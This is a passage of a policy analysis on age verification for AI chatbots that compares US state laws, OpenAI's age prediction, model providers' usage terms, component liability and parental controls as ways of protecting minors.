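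The deployer can also use the conversation to notice other companies' mistakes about a user's age. If a user whose phone reports "18 and over" asks a chatbot for help with his tenth-grade biology homework, the deployer has a reason to doubt the signal.

Shared devices cause similar mistakes. In *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026), the Age Verification Providers Association points out that a device setting may show who usually uses a tablet but not who is holding it now. A service can check the person in front of the screen and check again later. The association compares device-only checks to an age check at the entrance to a shopping centre, which nobody relies on to keep children out of the casino inside. Its members sell age checks to services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem is real because families do share tablets.

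An age check at the service also applies only to people who use chatbots, whereas Texas requires a check of everyone who opens an app store account.

### The restaurant and its suppliers

Deployers control their products, which is a strong reason to make them protect minors but a weaker reason to make them determine which users are minors. A company can adjust its chatbot using an age check that someone else did.

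Winecoff and Cooper compare the deployer to a restaurant, which buys ingredients from farmers and distributors but remains responsible for serving safe food. The restaurant manages that risk by choosing its suppliers carefully, writing contracts, auditing and buying insurance. Similarly, a deployer could use the operating system's age signal, hire a verification provider or check ages itself, but it would be responsible for whether the result was good enough. They add that a law naming one source of age information would give companies less reason to develop better ones.

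The comparison works best for a deployer that can choose and inspect its suppliers, as a restaurant can check its fish and send it back. A start-up that receives an "18 and over" signal from a phone may not know how the user's age was established, and it can't make Apple or Google check more carefully.

The comparison with a restaurant is weaker still in California, where a deployer must normally accept the operating system's age signal. A restaurant under a similar rule would have to buy from one supplier and assume the fish was fresh unless it had strong evidence otherwise. The deployer still controls what its chatbot does, but has much less control over the quality of the age check.

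### Laws that require a check and laws that wait for knowledge

State chatbot laws disagree about whether a deployer must look for minors or only protect the ones it knows about.

California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026 and doesn't require deployers to check users' ages. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong think this definition, which Adam's Law keeps, probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. When a deployer knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. A deployer that doesn't know this has only the duties it owes to all users, such as maintaining a protocol for suicidal users.

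Adam's Law replaces those rules for minors. From January 1, 2027, a deployer must determine each user's age or give every user the minors' protections. Most of those protections do not start until July 1, but the law does not delay its deletion of the old rules for minors. Read literally, it leaves California without the old rules or most of the new protections for the first half of 2027, although deployers will already have to determine ages.

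Many companies could not avoid age checks by treating everyone as a minor, because the default settings would restrict their products too much. Those settings turn off memory and push notifications and limit each user to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change them for a child, and a deployer that skips the age check can change them only for users it actually knows to be adults. The limits might be acceptable for a homework helper, but a company whose customers pay for a companion character that remembers them probably couldn't accept them, so it will have to check ages.

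New York's law also takes effect on January 1. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, with exceptions for tools that can only do jobs such as customer service. It lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery, personal opinions and the use of personal matters the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier. A deployer may not offer these features to any user until it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor.

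Until the state's rules on permitted methods of checking age are in force, a deployer can accept a user's word that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the deployer. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the requirement to check contradicts the bill's own "actual knowledge" standard. The drafting is awkward, because the law defines a covered minor as someone the deployer actually knows to be a minor. But before offering an unsafe feature, a deployer must both have done the check and not know that the user is a minor. A company that skips the check therefore can't offer the feature, even if it doesn't know that the user is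 a minor.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) also obliges deployers to estimate the age of account holders and other users, using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Deployers must then meet certain duties towards users they know are under 18, such as blocking explicit content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

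These three states are still unusual. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the laws in place on September 1, before the governors of California and New York signed their newer ones. Most applied the extra protections only when a company knew, or had reason to know, that a user was a minor. Georgia requires age estimation, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

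Small differences in a law's wording can change how much attention a company must pay to signs of a user's age. Oregon's standard, "knows or has reason to believe", probably obliges companies to act on hints about age, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington requires actual knowledge but also covers chatbots directed at children. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This could amount to a ban on many products for minors, because it is hard to show that a chatbot is incapable of writing something.

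| Law or bill | What it covers | Must the deployer check age? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | No. Duties start when it knows of a minor | In force; rules for minors end January 1, 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | The same chatbots | Yes, unless everyone gets the minors' protections | January 1, 2027; most protections July 1 |
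| New York S. 9051-B | Most generative AI that holds a conversation | Yes, before it offers any listed feature | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation | Yes, by estimating age | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia SB 540 | Companion chatbots | Only in proportion to the risk of explicit content | 2027 |
| Oregon | Companion chatbots | No. Duties start when it has reason to believe a user is a minor | 2027 |
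| Washington | Companion chatbots | No. Duties start with actual knowledge, or if the chatbot is directed at children | 2027 |
| Federal GUARD Act | AI chatbots, with a ban on AI companions for minors | Yes | Passed by a Senate committee in April 2026 |

The GUARD Act would require a "reasonable age verification process" (quoted in Transformer) and would prohibit anyone under 18 from using an AI companion. These requirements are close to what Megan Garcia asked the senators for. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

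Other senators put more emphasis on parents and on the chatbot's behaviour. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June to promote child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment" (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Kim and Husted proposed to require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions between chatbots and children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Those rules would also fall on deployers, because only they can stop a chatbot from having romantic interactions with users.

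### From a prediction to a selfie

OpenAI announced in September 2025, weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued it, that it was building an "age-prediction system" to limit teenagers' exposure to sexual and other risky content. It added that it might ask for ID in some cases or countries, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). The company began using the system in ChatGPT in January 2026 and described it roughly like this:

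1. Software predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the age the user has stated, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time.
2. If the prediction is "under 18", or OpenAI is not confident either way, ChatGPT applies its teenage settings. These restrict content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play.
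3. An adult who gets the teenage settings by mistake can send a selfie through Persona, a verification provider, to get the full version back.

Most adults never have to send anything under this arrangement, because OpenAI asks for an image of their face only if it predicts that they are minors. How well this works depends on how often the prediction is wrong, and OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates.

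Invented numbers can at least show how the errors build up. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and its software correctly classifies 90% of minors and 95% of adults. The results depend heavily on how many users are minors.

| | 10% of users are minors | 1% of users are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who get the teenage version | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Minors who get the adult version | 10,000 | 1,000 |
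| Adults who get the teenage version | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Adults as a share of everyone restricted | 33% | 85% |

On a service with few minors, most of the people who get the teenage version are adults, even though the software classifies 95% of adults correctly. A companion service aimed at adults would therefore annoy many customers for each child it protected.

Appeals also create errors. On the service where 10% of users are minors, suppose half of the misclassified adults appeal and a fifth of the correctly classified minors also appeal. The verification provider then receives 40,500 selfies. If it wrongly accepts 10% of the minors who appeal, another 1,800 minors get the adult version, bringing the total to 11,800. Collecting 40,500 selfies is still far less intrusive than collecting one from each of the million users.

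These averages hide the hardest cases, which are users close to 18. Transformer quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who says there is "no meaningful way" to tell someone aged 17 and a half from an 18-year-old. A system could be very good at recognising 12-year-olds but little better than chance at recognising 17-year-olds, so parents would learn little from a single overall error rate. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require deployers that admit minors to publish a general description of how they identify likely children, but it does not require them to publish error rates.

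California may also push companies away from predicting age from behaviour. Eichen and Leong list methods from the state's proposed rules for users without an operating system signal, such as those who use only the website, and prediction is not among them. If the final rules do not accept it, a company might have to ask every such user for a face scan or a document, instead of only those who appeal.

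In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would block users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by November 25, and limit them to two hours a day until then. It said it would identify them with its own age model and outside tools, including Persona. A 16-year-old who misses a favourite character has much more reason to cheat on the appeal than one placed in ChatGPT's teenage settings, so Character.AI needs a more reliable check.

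Smaller services may do far less. The companion app Replika was supposed to exclude minors, but Italy's data protection authority found that it had operated without any age check and that the one added later was inadequate. Partly for these reasons, the authority fined its American maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025.

### Can a small company do this?

A start-up cannot easily copy OpenAI's system because it lacks the staff to build a prediction model and the millions of accounts to train one on. When California's legislature considered Adam's Law, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis.

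Part of the answer is that a start-up does not have to build anything so elaborate. It can rely on the operating system's signal in its app and pay a verification provider for each check on its website. A company that sells simulated relationships can reasonably treat the expense of keeping children out, or protecting them, as a cost of doing business.

Winecoff and Cooper would go further and limit the duties to services that have many users or pose the greatest risks. This would help a small company with a recipe chatbot. It should not help a companion app with 5,000 users and sexually explicit characters, because that app is clearly high-risk. The companies that most need to check ages would therefore still have to pay for it.

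Adam's Law makes a narrower concession. Deployers must have an independent auditor examine their child-safety practices, starting by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exempt deployers must still determine users' ages and protect minors.

### Thirty services, thirty passports

If every service checks age itself, more companies hold users' personal data. In a letter asking Georgia's governor to veto SB 540, CCIA (2026) warned that companies that receive IDs or biometric data become prime targets for identity thieves, and blamed age verification requirements for several serious breaches. Some people also have no ID to submit. Transformer cites an estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID and 34.5 million have none that is up to date.

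The Age Verification Providers Association replies that a service need not see any documents. A provider can check someone's age once and issue a reusable proof, which the person shows to each service. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing anything else, the services would not learn who the person is, and the provider would not learn which services they visit.

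That would solve most of the problem if deployers widely accepted the same proofs. Alexis Hancock of EFF told Transformer that she would prefer such a system but worries about the lack of rules around it. If someone proves they are under 18 one week and over 18 the next, a company could keep that fact and add it to a profile of them.

Some companies are also more tempted than others to misuse the data. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that regulators and journalists are watching OpenAI, which says it deletes verification data immediately. Smaller firms have less money and get less scrutiny, and in 2025 Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to share users' data with advertising partners. New York's law requires deployers to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterwards and forbids any other use of it. The rule may not cover chats that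 a company already holds, because the company did not collect them to check age.

### The first conversation

Age prediction needs a history of the user, so a 13-year-old might have several long conversations before the software has enough evidence. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account may never build one up.

Deployers can start every new user on the teenage version and unlock the other features once they have enough evidence that the user is an adult. Adults then have to either do without a few features for a while or prove their age at once. New York's law effectively requires this order, since the unsafe features stay off until the deployer has checked the user's age.

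Starting new users with the teenage version also means that a teenager gains nothing by opening another account. If new users got the adult version until the software classified them as minors, a teenager whom it caught could sign up again with another email address and get a few more weeks of the adult version.

In an app, the deployer can fill the gap with the operating system's signal, using its age band starting with the first message and watching for signs that it is wrong. In California, however, the deployer may not be free to act on every sign. The state requires "clear and convincing" information before a deployer can disregard a signal of "18 and over", and a prediction that a user is 70% likely to be 15 probably doesn't meet that standard. Legislators could fix this by letting a deployer apply the safer version whenever it reasonably doubts the signal.

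### Companies that would rather not know

A chatbot company earns more when users talk to it for longer, and many protections for minors are meant to reduce the time they spend talking. A law that applies only to known minors therefore gives a deployer a reason not to ask users their age, as COPPA did for websites. California's SB 243 has this weakness. Adam's Law and New York's law largely remove it, because a company that doesn't know a user's age must treat that user as a minor or do without the restricted features.

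They do not remove the incentive to choose a lenient check. Suppose the company in the earlier example adjusts its software to misclassify only 1% of adults, and it then misses 30% of minors. The number of adults given the teenage version falls from 45,000 to 9,000, which customers and investors will like. The number of minors given the adult version rises from 10,000 to 30,000, and nobody outside the company may notice. The Age Verification Providers Association reports that in Australia, which bars under-16s from social media, self-declaration was still the most common barrier teenagers in one study met when opening an account.

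Adult features can give a company a stronger commercial reason to verify age, but they also make mistakes more harmful. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to let verified adults create erotica with ChatGPT. Under that plan, any minor whom OpenAI mistakenly verified as an adult would also have access to erotica.

Fines help if someone can detect the failures. Adam's Law allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the amounts in the Digital Age Assurance Act. A child who suffers actual harm because a deployer broke the main rules on safer design can also sue. New York also addresses the tactic that worried Lichtman and Posner, in which a taxi business puts each cab in a separate company. A court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their structure to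 unreasonably avoid liability and this would prevent recovery.

An outside test of the software would be a more direct way to catch a lenient setting. Rules released by New York's attorney general require annual audits that assess the accuracy of age verification tools, according to Transformer. Under California's revenue exemption, a small companion service could choose its own setting in 2027 and wait five years for its first mandatory audit.

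## The case for making the model provider check

A small companion service that no auditor visits until 2032 may rent its model from a company as large as OpenAI or Google, which could intervene much sooner. A few model providers supply a great many services, so a rule for those providers would reach companies that a regulator might never hear of. OpenAI is a deployer when it runs ChatGPT, so the arguments about deployers apply to it there. It is harder to say what OpenAI owes to children who use chatbots that its customers build.

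A teddy bear called Kumma shows why a provider's help might be useful. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear, which ran on an OpenAI model, had explained how to find and light matches and talked at length about sex. OpenAI then suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy of Singapore, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). An age check on a phone would do nothing here because a child who talks to a bear doesn't open an app, but the provider could cut off the toymaker's access to the model.

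A provider can also change what the model writes. OpenAI has added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. For example, OpenAI wants a model to urge a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. If training achieves this, every app that uses the model benefits, including apps from start-ups that could not train a model themselves. But the model can apply these principles only if it has been told, or can infer, that the user is a teenager.

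### One message from a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a character in a companion app that everyone at school hates her. The message typically travels like this:

1. The app sends it to the companion company's server. The company knows which account it came from and may have an age band from the phone.
2. The server adds the character's instructions, earlier messages and anything it has stored about her.
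3. The server sends all this text to the provider, with a key that identifies the company paying for the request.
4. The model composes a reply, and the provider returns it to the server, which may filter it before she sees it.

| Information | Companion company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Her message and the character's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Her name or email address | Usually | Only if the text includes it |
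| Her phone's age band | If the app requested it | Only if the company passes it on |
| A code that distinguishes her from other users | Yes | Only if the company sends one |
| Which business is paying | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI calls the code in the fourth row a safety identifier. The companion company creates it by hashing her email address or username, which scrambles it so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. For someone who hasn't logged in, the company can send a code for that session instead. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

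With an identifier for each user, OpenAI can trace requests to one person and block that person without cutting off the whole app. It currently describes using these blocks against suspicious biological or chemical activity, not to protect minors. It also can't unblock an individual identifier, which would be a serious problem if it blocked people based on a guess about their age.

Some companies reach the model provider through another firm. Vercel, for instance, runs a gateway that forwards requests to OpenAI's models and has its own field for a safety identifier. Information about the user can get lost at each extra firm.

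How long the provider keeps the text depends on the contract. Google logs messages and replies from paying customers of its Gemini API for a limited time to detect violations, according to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). Google Cloud, which sells access under different terms, promises not to store messages or replies outside the customer's account for longer than it needs to produce the reply, unless the customer permits it. Businesses have good reasons to want that promise, but it leaves the provider little history from which to infer a user's age.

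### Passing the age band along

The simplest way for a companion company to tell the model a user's age is to write "This user is 13 to 15" in the instructions. That needs no new technology, but the model has to weigh the sentence against everything else in the conversation, including a teenager's insistence that she is 25. A separate field that only the app could fill in would be harder for the user to override, and the provider could apply filters based on it. OpenAI's published examples of requests with safety identifiers show no field for age.

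Providers have made some related tools. Anthropic tells organisations that it may offer a child-safety system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This prompt suits a product used only by children better than one used by people of all ages. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced written policies on six subjects, including romantic or violent role play and harmful body ideals. Developers can give these policies to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and use the results to filter conversations, but they still have to decide which users get the filter.

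OpenAI could also send age information to other companies' apps. It predicts ChatGPT users' ages, and its "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature lets people log in to those apps with their ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the feature shares information such as the user's name, email address or photo and, where relevant, their ChatGPT usage, but the terms don't list age. Adding an age band would give small deployers a check they couldn't build themselves, though only for people with ChatGPT accounts. It would also spread any mistake in OpenAI's prediction to other apps.

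### What three providers ask of their customers

| Provider | May customers serve minors? | What must customers do? | How does the provider enforce this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with a parent's consent | Keep age-inappropriate content from minors | Classifiers, blocks and suspension |
| Anthropic | Yes, with extra safeguards | Choose suitable measures, which may include age verification | Monitoring, periodic audits, suspension |
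| Google (Gemini API and Google Cloud) | No | Avoid services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them | Under the Cloud terms, immediate suspension on suspicion |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, or using its models for sexual or violent role play with minors. The policies don't specify how customers should identify minors. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement made customers responsible for what their users do and barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent. A customer can't reliably obey that rule without some idea of users' ages.

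Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans sexually explicit content for all users, so that protection doesn't depend on an age check. For products that serve minors, the company refers customers to separate guidelines, which list age verification as a possible safeguard. One of its developer pages describes the safeguards as required, but the guidelines mostly use "should". Anthropic may ask a customer with a high violation rate to adopt the safeguards, and may suspend the customer if it refuses.

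Google's written rule is the strictest. Read literally, it excludes toys and any general chatbot that teenagers are likely to use. That looks like collateral censorship by contract, since a company with a lawful maths tutor for 12-year-olds has to find another model.

Some customers also seem to ignore the rule. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, but searching for toys that advertise Gemini is a fairly easy way to enforce the rule.

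### Checking every user

A provider could require every app to send its users to the provider's own login page for an age check. This would be expensive and intrusive. The companion company can switch model providers without telling anyone, so a teenager might need a new check after each switch, and adults would have to identify themselves to a company they hadn't chosen to deal with. The provider would also learn who was behind conversations that now reach it with, at most, a scrambled code for the user.

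The model provider could try to infer age from the text instead. A message about ninth grade is some evidence, but the text also contains the character's instructions and the story so far, and the user may be writing lines for a character much older or younger than they are. The deployer has the same text as well as the account history, so it should usually make the better guess. The provider's check would therefore be less accurate and, based on the cost comparison, more expensive.

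### Vetting the customer

Vetting companies is more realistic, because the provider already has a contract with them. The provider could ask each company at sign-up whether its product is for minors, how it will check ages, and what its chatbot will do differently for a child.

PIRG tested what model providers ask before granting access. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card, while Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes for each. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said she would at least want a list of everyone making a product for children.

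That request seems modest, since OpenAI used to do more. According to its changelog, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and that November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for companies that give others direct access to its models. It doesn't require approval merely because a company's app uses a model, so a companion app can launch without it.

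Reviewing every customer would be wasteful, since most don't make chatbots for the public. If a hypothetical provider had 100,000 customers, 2% of them made consumer chatbots, and each review cost $500, reviewing everyone would cost $50 million, while reviewing only the chatbot makers would cost $1 million. Those companies can be hard to identify, because one that expects trouble can describe its companion app as a writing tool, much as the poker sites disguised deposits as purchases of golf balls. The provider can often detect this by comparing the description with the instructions the app sends to the model.

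A ban is also hard to enforce. FoloToy still advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models after OpenAI suspended it, although OpenAI told PIRG that the suspension remained in place. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened an account under another name. Landymore also suggests it may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which a ban can't block.

Providers have a reasonable argument for leaving most of the work to customers. Anthropic tells organisations that they are best placed to understand how people use their products, which is probably true of an established education company but less convincing for a firm that the provider knows only by an email address. Cross objects that companies with no child-safe version of their own chatbots let strangers build children's products from the same technology.

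### Making the model respond to an age signal

Regulation could instead require the provider to accept an age band from the deployer, train the model to respond suitably, and publish test results for each band. The provider wouldn't have to find out anyone's age. A start-up could then get a reasonably safe version for teenagers by filling in one field.

In Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's terms, this is joint care, because the signal and the model's training each make the other more useful. The deployer still needs its own protections, since a model can decline romantic role play but can't turn off the app's push notifications or stop the company from selling a child's data.

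A legislature would have to decide what an empty age field means. If the model treats it as "adult", a careless company loses nothing by leaving it blank. If the model treats it as "child", it may refuse legitimate requests from hospitals and law firms, as well as requests from programs with no human user, such as one that sorts invoices overnight. The provider could avoid most of these problems by applying the child's version by default only to customers that run consumer chatbots, but it would need at least some vetting to identify them.

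California would also need to amend its signal law, which doesn't clearly let a developer pass the phone's age band to a model provider.

### How the law treats suppliers of parts

Product liability law has dealt with similar chains for decades. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, contains the usual American rule. The seller of a component is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Selling a sound component to a company that uses it badly doesn't normally make the seller liable.

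Model providers facing broad liability for children's apps might well refuse to supply good apps along with bad ones, as some suppliers of implant materials did. DuPont sold Teflon to a company called Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that failed inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont. Courts generally refused to hold DuPont liable, but the lawsuits still frightened suppliers, and some stopped selling materials for implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect these suppliers.

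Megan Garcia used the component rule in a lawsuit over a chatbot. She sued both Character.AI's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue Google as a component manufacturer because she had alleged that it substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge ruled only that her allegations were sufficient, and the parties later settled.

A provider that sells access through an automated sign-up page participates much less than that. But if it reviews a companion app and suggests design changes, it comes closer to substantial participation. The rule may therefore discourage vetting that would protect children, much as *Prodigy* discouraged moderation. A legislature that wants providers to vet customers could state that vetting doesn't count as participation.

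The comparison with Teflon also favours providers too much, because DuPont couldn't watch an implant after selling the material, whereas a provider processes every message and can stop service at any time. If an ordinary model encourages a child's suicidal thoughts without special instructions from the app, a court could find the model itself to be a defective component.

Contracts move some of these costs back to the deployer. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover its losses from claims over their applications. This gives OpenAI some protection when the customer is a large toy company, but almost none when it is a start-up with no assets, like Lichtman and Posner's delivery driver.

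### Which statutes reach a provider

Few of the laws on age and chatbots apply to a company that only supplies the model. California's SB 243 covers whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, and selling API access to another business doesn't fit that description well. The new duties in New York and Colorado fall on the company offering the chatbot. California's signal law, the app store laws and COPPA also place their main duties on companies other than the model supplier.

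Usage policies fill part of this gap, but they are agreements between the provider and its customer. A parent generally can't sue to enforce one, and the provider can rewrite it at any time. If a legislature wants model providers to vet customers or accept age signals, the statute will have to name model providers.

### Models that anyone can download

Neither user checks nor customer vetting works once a provider has published a model's weights. The person running the model sends the provider no requests and needs no key, so the provider can't see who is using it or cut anyone off. The provider could ask for ID before the download, but one adult could then pass copies to anyone. It can still train the model to adjust its answers to the age band it is given, and the downloaded model keeps that training. But any user can enter "18 and over", and one with some skill can alter the weights to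 weaken the training.

Open-weight models also limit what vetting by model providers can achieve, because a rejected service can switch to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 unsafe companion services rent a model from a large provider, and vetting cuts off 48 (60%) of those. If half of the 48 switch to an open-weight model, vetting has stopped only 24 of the original 100.

A law could still reach some of those 24, because running a large model takes expensive computers and many start-ups rent them. A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it receives the same text and payment details as any other provider, so the law could require it to vet its customers too. When a 15-year-old runs a smaller model on the family computer, no host is involved, and only the people at home can notice.

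## The case for leaving age control to parents

Parents know their child's age without a face scan or a passport, and they often know things an age band doesn't show, such as whether their 15-year-old is lonely. Ben Sperry of ICLE has made the fullest economic argument for leaving age control to parents.

### Why Sperry prefers parents to app stores

In his 2023 brief, Sperry starts from the cost of getting consent and uses YouTube as evidence. Under a 2019 settlement with the FTC, YouTube stopped collecting personal data from people who watched children's channels, which ended personalised advertising there. A working paper he cites found that creators of children's videos then produced 13% less content and that views of their channels fell by 22%. Sperry expects other services to respond to consent rules by spending money on keeping minors out rather than on making something safe for them.

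He then compares the parties that could do the work. He accepts that an app store can learn a customer's age and ask a parent more cheaply than a social network can, but he thinks parents and teenagers working together can do better. They already have filters from phone carriers and controls on routers and devices, and they can choose not to buy the phone.

ICLE adds that parents' decision to buy smartphones shows they think the benefits far outweigh the drawbacks. That may be true of the phone as a whole, but a mother who buys one so her son can call after football practice hasn't approved of companion chatbots.

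Sperry doesn't put a price on parents' time, but he probably should, because parental controls could cost more than commercial age checks. He cites a court's finding that these checks cost at least $40,000 per 100,000, or 40 cents each. If one user in ten is a minor, a service pays for ten checks, or $4, for each minor. At $20 an hour, 12 minutes of a parent's time is also worth $4, and setting up controls on a phone and several apps could easily take longer.

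The case for parental control depends mainly on collateral censorship. An age check at the app store also applies to adults, and some will refuse it and lose access. When a parent blocks a chatbot, only one child loses access, and the parent can change the decision the same day.

### When a parent doesn't answer

Sperry also argues that the default matters whenever consent takes effort. If the law blocks an app until a parent approves it, a busy parent's silence has the same effect as a refusal. Some children then lose access to an app their parents would have allowed. The Supreme Court raised a similar objection in *Brown*, a 2011 case about violent video games.

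This argument can support either side, depending on what parents want. Suppose 40 of every 100 parents never get round to acting, whatever they think of the app.

| Parents who would allow the app | Children wrongly kept out if the default is no access | Children wrongly let in if the default is access |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 32 | 8 |
| 20 of 100 | 8 | 32 |

Parents' real opinions of chatbots cover about that range. For *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. About eight in ten parents would accept their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, but only 18% would accept it for emotional support or advice, and a majority would not. Sperry's reasoning therefore supports open access to a search tool but blocking a companion chatbot until a parent agrees.

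The two mistakes may not be equally bad, either. If wrongly letting a child in does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping one out, blocking the app by default is better unless more than 75% of parents would allow it.

Sperry thinks a narrower law might survive in court. It would require app stores that actually know a user's age to follow the parents' stated wishes about what is suitable. Adults would not have to prove anything, and an app would stay available unless a parent objected. California's age signal is closer to this than the Texas law is because it starts with what a parent enters, but California requires everyone who sets up a new device to give an age. Sperry's version would do nothing for a child whose parents state no wishes. It would also give app stores a reason not to learn users' ages, as COPPA did for websites.

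The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026) recommends a compromise in which controls start at their strictest setting but can be relaxed, and stores ask for parental consent only when an app's rating is above the user's age. If 4 of the 30 apps a teenager wants have such a rating, the parents get 4 requests instead of 30. The ratings would have to be accurate, though, and the report also recommends that an independent body audit them.

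### What parents can switch on

*A Cure Worse Than the Scroll* (Marar, 2026) points out that parents can already require approval for every download, restrict websites and limit screen time on an iPhone. Google offers similar controls. A family that wants the consent step in the Texas law can therefore have it without the law. It can also restrict the chatbot's website, which the law does not restrict.

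These controls can fail even when parents use them. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) describes the family of J.F., an autistic boy in Texas whose mother sued Character.AI. His parents had banned social media at home and limited his device to apps rated 12+ or lower. Character.AI's rating was just within that limit, and J.F. downloaded the app at 15 without telling them. Requiring parents to approve every download might have alerted them, but Virginia's proposal would not have, because the app was rated for an age below his.

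Chatbot companies also offer controls inside the app. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a parent invites a teenager to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the teenager has to accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory, voice mode or image generation. When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

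Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see a list of up to ten topics that the teenager raised with Meta's AI assistant in the past week, but not the messages (Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*). Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) also described a planned switch that would let parents turn off chats with AI characters. Meta now blocks all teen accounts from those characters, so parents don't have to turn the chats off themselves.

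Linking accounts also lets the company know that the user is a minor without anyone sending a document. But it depends on the teenager's cooperation, since a teenager can decline the invitation or unlink the account later. OpenAI notifies the parent of the unlinking, but it can't stop the teenager from opening another company's chatbot. Sperry identifies parents and teenagers "working together" as the cheapest avoider, but the families most worried about a chatbot may be the ones in which parents and teenagers no longer work together.

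### How many parents use the controls

About half of parents use controls on their children's phones. In early 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, surveyed 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States. It found that 47% of parents used controls on smartphones and 35% on game consoles (*Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds*, FOSI 2025). In spring 2026 FOSI surveyed the same numbers of Americans, plus 1,003 parents and 1,003 children in Australia. Among families with smartphones, 49% had controls on the phone and 68% had at least one household rule (FOSI 2026).

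Far fewer parents use the tools inside individual apps. The California Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) cites 2024 figures in which fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teen accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. These figures are old, but linked chatbot accounts are more like these tools than like phone settings, because a parent has to set them up separately with each company. OpenAI's announcements don't give the share of teenage users whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 that he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed its own figure, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported.

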